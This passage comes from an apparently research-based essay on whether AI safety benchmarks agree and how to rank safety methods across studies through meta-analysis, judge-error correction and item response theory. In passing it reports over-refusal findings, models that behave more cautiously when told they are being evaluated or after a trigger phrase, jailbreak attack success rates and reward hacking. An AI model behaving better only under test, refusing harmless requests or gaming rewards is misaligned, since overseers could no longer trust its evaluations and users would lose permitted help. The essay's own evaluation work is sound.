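A second study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), avoided some of these problems by using more models and more test cases. It ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. In R-Judge, the model reads records of other agents' behaviour and judges whether each is safe or unsafe, so the benchmark doesn't test how the model itself acts. Eighteen models had valid results on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, but only five models completed AgentDojo.

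Across eighteen models, completing fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with recognising harmless records on R-Judge (rank correlation +0.02). When the team had only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that completed fewer harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless records. This earlier result could easily have been mistaken for a trade-off between caution and good judgement.

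Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the eighteen models, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated orders of seven models would correlate that strongly about 27% of the time, so chance alone could explain the original trade-off. Eighteen models is still a small sample, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

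The rank correlations below use the published scores. For R-Judge, the score is the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless.

| Benchmarks | Rank correlation, 18 models |
|---|---|
| AgentHarm and R-Judge | +0.02 |
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | −0.24 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | +0.38 |

Together they give a W of 0.37, barely above the 0.33 expected from random orders. This result doesn't depend on AgentDojo, unlike that of Li and colleagues. For example, Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm, second from last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge.

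The model's first place on AgentHarm may have little to do with safety. The score is based on how many steps of a harmful task the agent completes, and refusals don't count separately, so a weak model that tries to do something harmful and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

### Safety benchmarks agree less than capability benchmarks

These agent studies cover only a few benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, none of which involved agents. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't separate the models or that seemed to reward correct formatting more than correct answers. They then grouped the other 48 by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

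Benchmarks for the same capability concept mostly ranked the models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. The gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so it isn't limited to older, weaker models.

Capability benchmarks also agreed when they measured different concepts. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. So, unlike safety, capability behaves almost like a single quantity when models are ranked.

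Models that did better on refusal benchmarks, which reward turning down harmful requests, tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which reward answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The average correlation was −0.42. A model that refuses everything would come first on refusal benchmarks and last on over-refusal benchmarks.

A benchmark's label can also be misleading. In one question from BBQ, a well-known test for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

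Whether two benchmarks agree can depend more on how they score answers than on what they test. Desai and colleagues used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to test whether sharing a concept or sharing a scoring format predicts more agreement. When they separated formats into multiple choice, exact matching of free text and scoring by a language model, both concept and format predicted agreement, but format had about twice the effect. When they only distinguished scoring by a language model from all other formats, sharing a concept no longer predicted more agreement. Similarly, gender and racial bias scores from one benchmark agreed far more than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

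Safety may depend on the task, the user and the standards that apply, so good benchmarks could rank the same models differently. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

### How much depends on the judge?

Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty, because the scores may depend on how its instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) isolated this effect. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the same answers using twelve differently worded prompts, all based on the same definition of harm.

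The measured rates of harmful answers varied widely, from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording of the judge's instructions rather than from deliberate changes, such as asking the judge to check each claim separately. The rate varied by far the most for requests about copyright, by up to 39.6 percentage points, while the judge never counted an answer about harassment as harmful under any wording.

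The order of the models changed much less. The average tau between two prompts was 0.89, so two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. Most reversals involved models with similar rates. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two of the prompts in 83.6% of the samples. DeepSeek V3 was reliably the least safe. MiniMax M2's place as the safest model was less secure, because it changed places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the samples, although Zhang also calls its place stable.

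In a second experiment, three different models shared the judging, and the average tau fell to 0.74, which means about two of the 15 pairs were ordered differently. Both the judge and the prompt varied in that experiment, so it can't show how much each contributed.

A network meta-analysis pools effects, which can change even when the order of the models doesn't. DeepSeek came last both with the prompt that gave it its lowest rate of harmful answers and with the prompt that gave it its highest. With the first prompt, GPT-4.1's rate was 3.2%, and the odds of a harmful answer were 4.6 times as high for DeepSeek. With the second, GPT-4.1's rate was 5.2%, and the odds were 10.9 times as high for DeepSeek. If two benchmark studies had used these two prompts, a meta-analysis would treat the difference between the odds ratios as heterogeneity between the studies, even though the answers were the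 same.

Judges can also be unsure whether an answer is safe. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models (124 million to 4 billion parameters) on five benchmarks. On four of them, a harmful answer scored 0, a safe one 1 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Many answers scored 0.5 because small models often produce irrelevant or incoherent text, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. The five benchmarks ranked the models differently. Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AirBench, while a Llama 3.2 model led on Simple Safety Tests.

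An invented example shows why half marks are a problem. Model X refuses 50% of the harmful requests and obeys the rest. Model Y refuses 20% and answers the rest with nonsense.

| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Count as harmful (0) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Count as safe (1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Leave out | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shaik and colleagues tried several such rules on real results. For 16 of the models, they could also compare two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On HarmBench, GPT-4o classified 55% of answers as ambiguous, and models' ranks varied by an average of 7.4 places depending on the rule. With Llama as the judge, they varied by an average of 4.5 places. On Simple Safety Tests, which has short and obviously dangerous requests, GPT-4o classified only 6% of answers as ambiguous, and ranks varied by less than one place on average.

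The two judges gave the same score to 75% of the HarmBench answers. One scored an answer as harmful and the other scored it as safe in only 4% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was ambiguous. These disagreements should matter much less for capable models that write clearly, and the larger models in the comparison did receive fewer ambiguous scores on AirBench.

### Different qualities, or one quality measured badly?

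Agreement may be low because the benchmarks measure different qualities, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting hidden instructions, and a model can do well on one without doing well on the other. Or the benchmarks may all be poor measures of a single quality, safety.

Random error alone is unlikely to explain the correlation of −0.24 between AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores in Wang and colleagues' study. AgentHarm had 44 tasks, so chance in the choice of tasks would give each model's score a standard error of at most about 0.075 if the tasks are independent. The eighteen models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, far more than such errors could produce. InjecAgent had up to 300 cases per model, so its random error should generally be smaller. If both benchmarks measured the same quality, the correlation should be strongly positive.

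Systematic faults are harder to rule out. A benchmark may consistently give models credit for something other than safety, and adding questions won't fix that. For example, R-Judge's usual score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that calls every record unsafe would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can partly tell safe from unsafe records. Scoring the same answers with a different measure would change the models' order.

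The best way to separate the two explanations is to compare benchmarks that target the same behaviour. If they agree, the disagreement elsewhere probably reflects real differences between behaviours. Wang and colleagues found such agreement between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which both measure compliance with harmful requests. They combined StrongREJECT's forbidden requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After an adjustment for general knowledge, the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, but with a wide uncertainty interval, from 0.17 to 0.97.

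AgentDojo and InjecAgent should be another good test, because both measure prompt injection, but Li and colleagues found almost no variation on InjecAgent, and Wang and colleagues had only five models on AgentDojo. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement within refusal and within bias, which counts against a simple version of the first explanation, unless "refusal" and "bias" also each cover several different things.

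The evidence suggests that safety consists of several quantities, while capability is close to a single one. Otherwise it is hard to explain why models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks. Poor measurement seems to add to the disagreement between rankings, especially when models are weak or benchmarks use different scoring formats.

### What this means for a pooled score

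The two explanations call for different treatment. If every benchmark measured one quality with independent errors, averaging would be the right remedy, because the errors would partly cancel. With *k* benchmarks and an average correlation of *r* between them, the reliability of the average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability means the share of the variation in the pooled score that comes from the common quality. The average correlation in the eighteen-model study was about 0.05, so three benchmarks give a reliability of 0.14. Reaching 0.80 would take 76 benchmarks, or six if the average correlation were 0.40. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share, such as a judge that scores nonsense as safe.

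If the benchmarks measure different qualities, the order of the models depends on how much weight each quality gets, and a more precise average doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B at 0.89 on AgentHarm and 0.32 on InjecAgent, where higher is safer, and GPT-4o at 0.47 and 0.90. With equal weights, GPT-4o leads by 0.69 to 0.61, but Llama leads if AgentHarm gets more than 58% of the weight. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers has good reason to care more about InjecAgent, while one that offers an agent to anonymous users may care more about AgentHarm.

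A pooled score can still be useful when its parts don't correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five signs that needn't rise and fall together, because the score doesn't treat them as measurements of one hidden quality. An AI safety score could work in the same way, but someone would have to justify the choice of parts and weights on grounds other than correlation. Otherwise it would be better to publish a separate ranking for each kind of behaviour, as medical reviewers usually do when they analyse deaths and side effects separately.

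### From models to methods

Benchmarks that rank models differently can still rank safety methods in the same order. Suppose one benchmark is harder for model P and another is harder for model Q, so they rank the two models in opposite orders. A method that halves the odds of an unsafe answer on both benchmarks would still rank above one that cuts them by a quarter. Comparing each model with and without a method removes the differences between models that may have caused the disagreement.

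The previous section listed the effects of four consistency-training methods on four kinds of misalignment. Ranking the methods by their average effect on each kind gives a W of 0.18, compared with an average of 0.25 for random orders. That is no more agreement than the model studies found, but it is very little evidence, since random orders of four methods agree at least that well more than half the time.

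The measurement problems carry over more directly. If a benchmark gives half marks for nonsense, a method that damages a model can appear to make it safer. A base model that obeyed every harmful request would score 0, and a method that made it produce only gibberish would raise its score to 0.5. This concern is realistic because two of those four consistency-training methods left models barely better than guessing on a test of general knowledge.

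The near-perfect scores on InjecAgent also make it hard to compare safety methods, because no method can improve the score of a base model that already resists all 50 attacks. To compare them, researchers would need harder attacks or a more vulnerable base model, and either choice could change how large the methods' effects are.

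## Can methods be ranked if they were tested on different benchmarks?

Safety researchers choose their own benchmarks, base models and judges, so two methods often have no test in common. If each study also tested the base model, a network meta-analysis can still compare the methods by subtracting one method's improvement over the base model from the other's. The reliability of this comparison depends mostly on how similar the two tests were.

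### Subtracting two effects

Suppose one team tests method A and finds a log odds ratio of −1.2 against the base model, with a standard error of 0.3. Another team tests method B on a different benchmark and finds −0.7, with a standard error of 0.4. The indirect estimate is

effect of A versus B = −1.2 − (−0.7) = −0.5,

which means the odds of an unsafe answer are 39% lower with A than with B. For a base model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of questions, that would be 7% with A and 11% with B.

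We subtract the effects but add their variances, because an error in either study changes the difference. *Simulation evaluation of statistical properties of methods* gives the same rule for drug trials. The standard error is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the 95% interval runs from −1.48 to 0.48. This corresponds to odds ratios from 0.23 to 1.62, so A could be far better than B or clearly worse.

The same figures give A an 84% probability of being better, since Φ(0.5/0.5) is 0.84. Most readers would probably find that more convincing than an interval that includes zero, although both describe the same evidence.

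Indirect comparisons are imprecise partly because they rely on two separate sets of base-model answers. If one study had tested A, B and the base model together, the base model's answers and the error in them would have cancelled out of the difference between A and B. According to *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, an indirect estimate needs about four times as many trials as a direct one to reach the same precision, assuming that the trials are equally precise, heterogeneity is the same everywhere and each comparison has the same number of trials. The variances of the two comparisons add together, so each comparison needs twice as many trials as a direct one would, making four times as many in total.

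The 84% also holds only if effects don't vary between benchmarks. If each method's effect varied with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5, the variance of the difference would grow by 2 × 0.5², and the probability that A is better on average would fall to 72%. We can't estimate τ from a single study of each method.

### What has to be alike

The subtraction relies on transitivity, the assumption that if A's team had also tested B, it would have found the same effect for B, on average, as B's team did. Salanti and colleagues call conditions that could make this assumption false "effect modifiers".

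Not every difference between benchmarks matters. If one benchmark doubles the odds of an unsafe answer both with and without the method, the odds ratio stays the same. For drug trials, *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* lists differences in study design, in how researchers measure the outcome and in effect modifiers as threats. For safety methods, at least six conditions could change the effect:

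| Condition | How it can change a method's measured effect |
|---|---|
| Base model | A method can work at one model size and fail at another, as inoculation midtraining did |
| Harm category | A method can reduce reward hacking but increase sycophancy |
| Test difficulty | A base model that already passes almost every question leaves little to improve |
| Judge | The judge may misread the kind of answer that one method produces |
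| Number of attempts | Counting the worst of ten answers gives a different effect from counting one answer |
| Tuning effort | A method looks better if its testers searched longer for good settings |

In the example, such differences would need to be worth only 0.5 on the log odds scale to account for A's whole advantage:

| Part of A's lead due to test conditions | Real difference (estimate) | Probability that A is better |
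|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | 16% |

Nobody can tell from the data which row is right. Larger benchmarks would make the problem worse, because they would shrink the standard error but not the bias. With unlimited questions, an analysis that ignored a bias of 0.5 would give A a 100% probability of being better even if the two methods were equally good.

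A bias of 0.5 is quite plausible. In the HarmBench experiment in the previous section, rewording the judge's instructions changed the odds ratio between two models from 4.6 to 10.9, or by 0.86 on the log scale. That experiment compared models, but the emergent-misalignment papers give an example with a safety method. Inoculation prompting had an average log odds ratio of −0.65 in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments and about −1.2 in O'Brien and colleagues'. This gap of 0.57 is why the comparison of inoculation midtraining with Interleaving++ in the first section gave a factor of about seven through the base model and about twelve through inoculation prompting.

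Reviewers who know the effect modifiers can try to adjust for them. They then have to choose the population in which to compare the treatments. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* gives the subtraction formula for a specified population. For safety methods, the population would be a particular mixture of requests and base models.

### Checking indirect against direct evidence

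If a third team compares A with B directly, we can test for consistency, which means agreement between the direct and indirect estimates. Suppose the third team finds +0.3 in favour of B, with a standard error of 0.3. The direct and indirect estimates differ by 0.8, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58. The p-value is 0.17, so a conventional test wouldn't detect a conflict even though the two estimates favour different methods. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of +0.09, which makes the methods look about equal.

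The test is weak because the indirect estimate is imprecise. If the true inconsistency were 0.5, enough to explain A's whole lead, the test would detect it only about 14% of the time.

Riley and colleagues cite a review that found inconsistency in about one in eight medical networks. They warn that tests for inconsistency usually have little power, so the true proportion could be higher, and that many reviewers never run them. In their heart-attack network, a test of the whole network did not detect the conflict in one pair described in the first section. With about a dozen pairs to check, that conflict could also be due to chance.

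A consistency check needs a closed loop, in which the same two methods are connected both directly and indirectly. The direct and indirect evidence must come from different studies, because within one study that tests A, B and the base model, the three effects always add up exactly. Every triangle in the emergent-misalignment network comes from a single paper, so none can be used to check consistency. The only available check is to compare the two papers' results for inoculation prompting, which differ by 0.57.

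*Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* points out that nobody can assess consistency if methods A and B share only a comparator. The comparison then relies entirely on a judgement that the studies are similar enough.

When a check finds inconsistency, Riley and colleagues advise reviewers to look for a cause, such as a group of studies with a different design or a high risk of bias. Reviewers can include that feature in the model or leave those studies out. If they find no cause, they can treat the inconsistency as an extra source of random variation, which widens the intervals.

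### When the network falls apart

Sometimes the studies don't share a comparator. If one paper compares A only with C and another compares B only with D, no chain of comparisons connects A to B, so the difference between them can't be calculated by subtraction.

Reviewers could still compare the raw scores, which medical statisticians call an unanchored comparison, but differences between the models and tests can then look like differences between the methods. Suppose the base model's rate of unsafe answers is 40% on A's benchmark and 10% on B's. If A lowers the rate to 12% and B lowers it to 6%, B has the better raw score, even though A cut the odds of an unsafe answer by 80% and B by only 43%.

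Whether a network is connected can also depend on how reviewers define the comparator. For example, one paper's base model may be a Llama model and another's a Qwen model. If reviewers treat both as "the base model", they connect the network but have to assume that the choice of model doesn't change the methods' effects. They can avoid that assumption by treating the two models as different comparators, but the network may then be disconnected.

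One new study can reconnect a network of comparisons that has split in two. If five methods are on one side of the gap and four on the other, a study comparing one method from each side gives an estimate for all 20 pairs across the gap. However, an error in that study would shift all 20 estimates by the same amount, so several such studies would be safer. They would also be much cheaper than new drug trials if developers released their code and models, so researchers should usually run the missing comparison instead of relying on assumptions about it.

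### Comparing attack success rates

Many safety studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which testers got a model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two such rates is evidence that one system is safer or one attack more effective. They set out two conditions that are sufficient together:

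- Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing.
- Measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the need for coherence with survival rates. A doctor would not compare three-year survival with an old treatment to two-year survival with a new one, however many patients the studies had. AI researchers make similar comparisons because "attack success rate" can refer to several different quantities. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a team reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival's. The team generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and counted the best-scoring one, but generated only one answer with the rival's. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent answers would succeed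 98% of the time.

The number of attempts also changes the measured effect of a safety method. If the chance of an unsafe answer is *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a method halves *p* from 10% to 5% on every question:

| Attempts per question | Base model | With the method | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | −0.75 |
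| 10 | 65% | 40% | −1.03 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | −2.78 |

The method is the same in every row, but its log odds ratio is almost four times as large with 50 attempts as with one. The effect in percentage points also changes, from 5 to 25 and back to 7. A network meta-analysis that mixed these studies would treat this variation as heterogeneity, or as differences between methods if each method had its own counting rule.

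Two rates can estimate the same quantity and still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected rate according to the judge is

(share of real successes it detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. The false difference is 0.57 on the log odds scale, which is again more than A's lead over B in our example.

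If researchers know the judge's error rates for each system, they can correct for them. They subtract the judge's false positive rate from the measured rate, then divide by the difference between its true and false positive rates. The corrected rate is 50% for both systems, from (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for one and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. For a safety method, that means checking the judge on the model's answers both with and without the method.

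The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for two Claude models whose rates were 24% and 40% with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, are more optimistic about judges. They tested models on Norwegian scenarios, using one AI model as an auditor to question the target and another to judge the conversation. They argue that reliable judges disagree mostly about the overall level of the scores, and that this disagreement largely cancels when one target's score is subtracted from another's. But the choice of auditor changed the differences between targets. Gautam and colleagues didn't separately measure how much of the judges' disagreement cancels, and it won't cancel if a safety method changes the style of the answers in a way that confuses the judge.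 They regard scores as comparable only if the scenarios, scoring rules, auditor, judge and sampling settings are all fixed.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same testing procedure is neither sufficient nor always necessary for comparing results. If developers train a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing. Researchers studying toxic speech in Canada would need different tests in English and French, but they could compare the results if both tests used the same definition of toxic speech. Two benchmarks can therefore be comparable even if they have no questions in common.

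Comparing harm categories is harder, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the questions. A benchmark may combine an easy test on one subject with a very hard test on another. Some questions may not be harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. They would accept a comparison between categories if both sets of questions were samples of what real users ask, since the rates would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

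### Testing one's own method

The team developed the method that got 392 answers. Comparisons run by developers tend to favour their own method, even when they act in good faith (see the first section).

Searching for good settings can itself bias a comparison. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings of its own method, and the measured effects have independent errors with a standard error of 0.3. The best measured effect will overstate the true effect by 0.46 on average, because the expected maximum of ten standard normal values is 1.54. If the team tries only one setting of a rival's method, this bias alone could produce a lead almost as large as A's. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another would remove it.

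Medicine has a similar problem with company-funded trials. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* describes evidence that such trials tend to report more favourable results for the sponsor's treatment. *Sponsorship Bias in Clinical Trials in the Dental Application of Probiotics* compared 23 trials at risk of sponsorship bias with 25 others. The estimated benefit was 0.6 larger on a standardised scale in the trials at risk (95% interval 0.3 to 0.9).

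New treatments may also look better in their first trial than in later ones. In *Assessment of early exaggerated treatment effects in orthodontic interventions using cumulative meta-analysis*, the final estimate was smaller than the first study's in 29 of 47 meta-analyses. This is weak evidence, since 47 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

A bias towards one's own method affects direct and indirect comparisons differently. If A's team and B's team each exaggerate their own method's effect against the base model by 0.3, the exaggerations cancel when we subtract one effect from the other to compare A with B. If A's team instead compares A directly with a poorly tuned version of B, the bias stays in the result. Salanti and colleagues think indirect evidence can occasionally be more reliable than direct evidence, and this could be such a case.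 The indirect comparison is still biased if one team exaggerates more than the other, or if only A's evidence comes from its own developers. A new method that only its inventors have tested would then have an advantage over an older one that independent researchers have also tested.

Reviewers can at least record who tested each method. In a network of lung cancer drugs, *Comparative efficacy and safety of second-line treatments* marked a drug as "sponsored" if its manufacturer had paid for the trial, then checked whether small trials favoured sponsored drugs. A review of safety methods could mark each result as coming from the method's developers, the developers of a rival method or an independent team.

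Unpublished results are harder to deal with. Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012), in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, compared a network of 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to one of the 51 that had matching publications. They could do this because the regulator had records of the other 23, but nobody seems to keep similar records of benchmark studies.

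Weak baselines can make any method look good. For safety methods, an obvious baseline is an instruction to be careful. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, it raised the models' estimated safety on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 on a log odds scale. On a typical question, that might multiply the odds of a safe answer by about five. The experiment was meant to imitate models that behave better during tests, but it also suggests that a new method should have to outperform a simple instruction. The instruction could also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the comparison should include those too.

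### Can shared questions link separate tests?

School examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different versions of an exam. They often use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version most common in recent safety work,

log odds of a safe answer = *a* × (θ − *b*),

where θ is the model's safety, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

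Comparing a safety method with the base model cancels out the difficulty *b*, but not the discrimination *a*. If the method raises θ from θ₀ to θ₁, the formula gives a change in log odds of *a* × (θ₁ − θ₀). Suppose A and B both raise θ by 0.7. The log odds ratio for an unsafe answer would be −0.7 on questions with a discrimination of 1, as it was for B, and about −1.2 on questions with a discrimination of 1.7, as it was for A. The two methods could therefore be equally good. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of the eight safety benchmarks they analysed, although averages over whole benchmarks should vary less.

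Item response theory can correct for this only if both benchmarks are on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain that the data alone don't fix the scale. The predictions stay the same if we add the same constant to every ability and difficulty, or if we divide them all by some number and multiply the discriminations by it. Two benchmarks analysed separately may therefore have different zero points and units.

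Examiners put two tests on the same scale by using anchors, which are questions or test-takers common to both. Suppose twenty questions appear in both benchmarks, and their difficulties are spread twice as widely on A's scale as on B's. One unit on B's scale then equals two on A's. If A raised safety by 0.6 and B by 0.4, each on its own scale, B's effect becomes 0.8 after conversion, and B ranks above A. The scales' different zero points don't matter because they cancel when we subtract the base model's score.

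Benchmarks can also be linked through AI models that were tested on more than one of them. Ho and colleagues linked 38 capability benchmarks through 179 models, using 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and assumed that one number could describe a model's capability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also uses models as anchors to link parts of a large set of questions.

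A handful of shared models may not be enough to link two benchmarks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven models that had taken two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. A model that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one, so even an update of the same test had changed the scale. Costa calculated that with six or seven shared models, researchers would reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in the slope that relates the two scales. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 models, and few studies of safety methods test that many.

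Linking has worked for safety tests that ask the same questions in different languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in ten languages. They removed questions that almost every model passed or failed, then chose as anchors the 40 whose properties differed least between English and the other languages. Their statistical model predicted answers fairly well even in a language left out of the fitting. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) similarly uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

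Separate safety benchmarks, however, may not measure the same quality, as the previous section showed. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed six benchmarks separately, without linking them. They consider it ill-posed to validate one safety benchmark against another because the benchmarks target different harms. They also warn that a question's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on which models took the test. Anchors that work for ordinary models might therefore work differently for models with a new safety method.

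Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did analyse eight benchmarks together. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test of harmful requests, with an over-refusal test at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
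- Contextual harm covers one more test of harmful requests and a test on health questions, and had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The number of factors is uncertain, because one version of their analysis supported two instead of three. Either way, no set of anchors could put all eight benchmarks on one safety scale, because a method that makes a model refuse more would do better on HarmBench and worse on the over-refusal test.

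Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single factor was enough for their main benchmark and just about enough for a second. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks covered only harmful requests, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also included over-refusal and truthfulness. Linking benchmarks therefore seems most promising when they test the same behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are good candidates, since models' safety estimates on the two correlated at 0.89.

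A method can also violate the statistical model's assumptions by working on only some questions. If it stops a language model from helping with one kind of crime and changes nothing else, a single θ describes the result badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues created a similar pattern by making models cautious only in one harm category or only after a trigger phrase. A statistic for detecting improbable combinations of answers flagged at least 80% of these runs, but also 10% of ordinary models. Reviewers could use the same check before trusting a linked score for a safety method.

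Anchor questions would add little work to each study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the models' order on refusal strictness with a rank correlation of 0.94, using only 25 well-chosen questions. If every study of refusal methods included the same 25 questions, reviewers would have a common measurement even when the main benchmarks differed. But developers could train on a public set, and a secret set would need someone to run it. Anchor questions also can't correct for different base models or unequal tuning, so they would work best if every study also tested the same open model and one well-known safety method.

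## What happened when AI systems and safety methods were ranked this way?

Medical researchers have used network meta-analysis at least twice to rank AI models by how accurately they answer medical questions. These rankings don't compare safety methods, but they show how the technique performs on question sets that weren't designed to be combined. The nearest equivalent for safety methods is a ranking of ways to make a model forget something, which comes from a single experiment rather than a meta-analysis.

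### Six rankings from 168 articles

*Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (2025) covers studies published up to October 2024 and ranks the models separately for six tasks. In the table, "top 3 diagnosis" means a case counts as correct if the right diagnosis is among the first three suggestions. The mean ranks were calculated from the published SUCRA values.

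| Task | Studies | Competitors | First place | SUCRA | Mean rank | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective questions | 105 | 30 | ChatGPT-4o | 92.1% | 3.3 | Aeyeconsult (91.9%) |
| Open-ended questions | 34 | 14 | ChatGPT-4 | 87% | 2.7 | Claude 2.1 (78%) |
| Top 1 diagnosis | 19 | 12 | People | 90% | 2.1 | Ada Health (84%) |
| Top 3 diagnosis | 7 | 8 | People | 71% | 3.0 | ChatGPT-4 (63%) |
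| Top 5 diagnosis | 7 | 11 | Claude 3 Opus | 97% | 1.3 | ChatGPT-4 (81%) |
| Triage and classification | 7 | 9 | Gemini | 96% | 1.3 | ChatGPT-4 (62%) |

The SUCRA values have no intervals. For the top 3 diagnosis, the winner's mean rank is only third out of eight, and none of the 28 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. The review still concludes that humans are more accurate at this task. Gemini's first place has better support, because it was significantly more accurate than three of its eight competitors, including ChatGPT-4.

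Some of the rankings on objective questions are hard to believe. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has a SUCRA of 77%, while two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have 74% and 24%. The review suggests that newer models may do badly because fewer studies have tested them. Differences between the question sets could also explain these rankings.

Aeyeconsult, which ranked second, is a chatbot for eye medicine built on GPT-4. Its rank above models tested in dentistry or cancer care depends on transitivity, which here means that its lead on eye questions would carry over to other fields. That seems unlikely for a specialised product.

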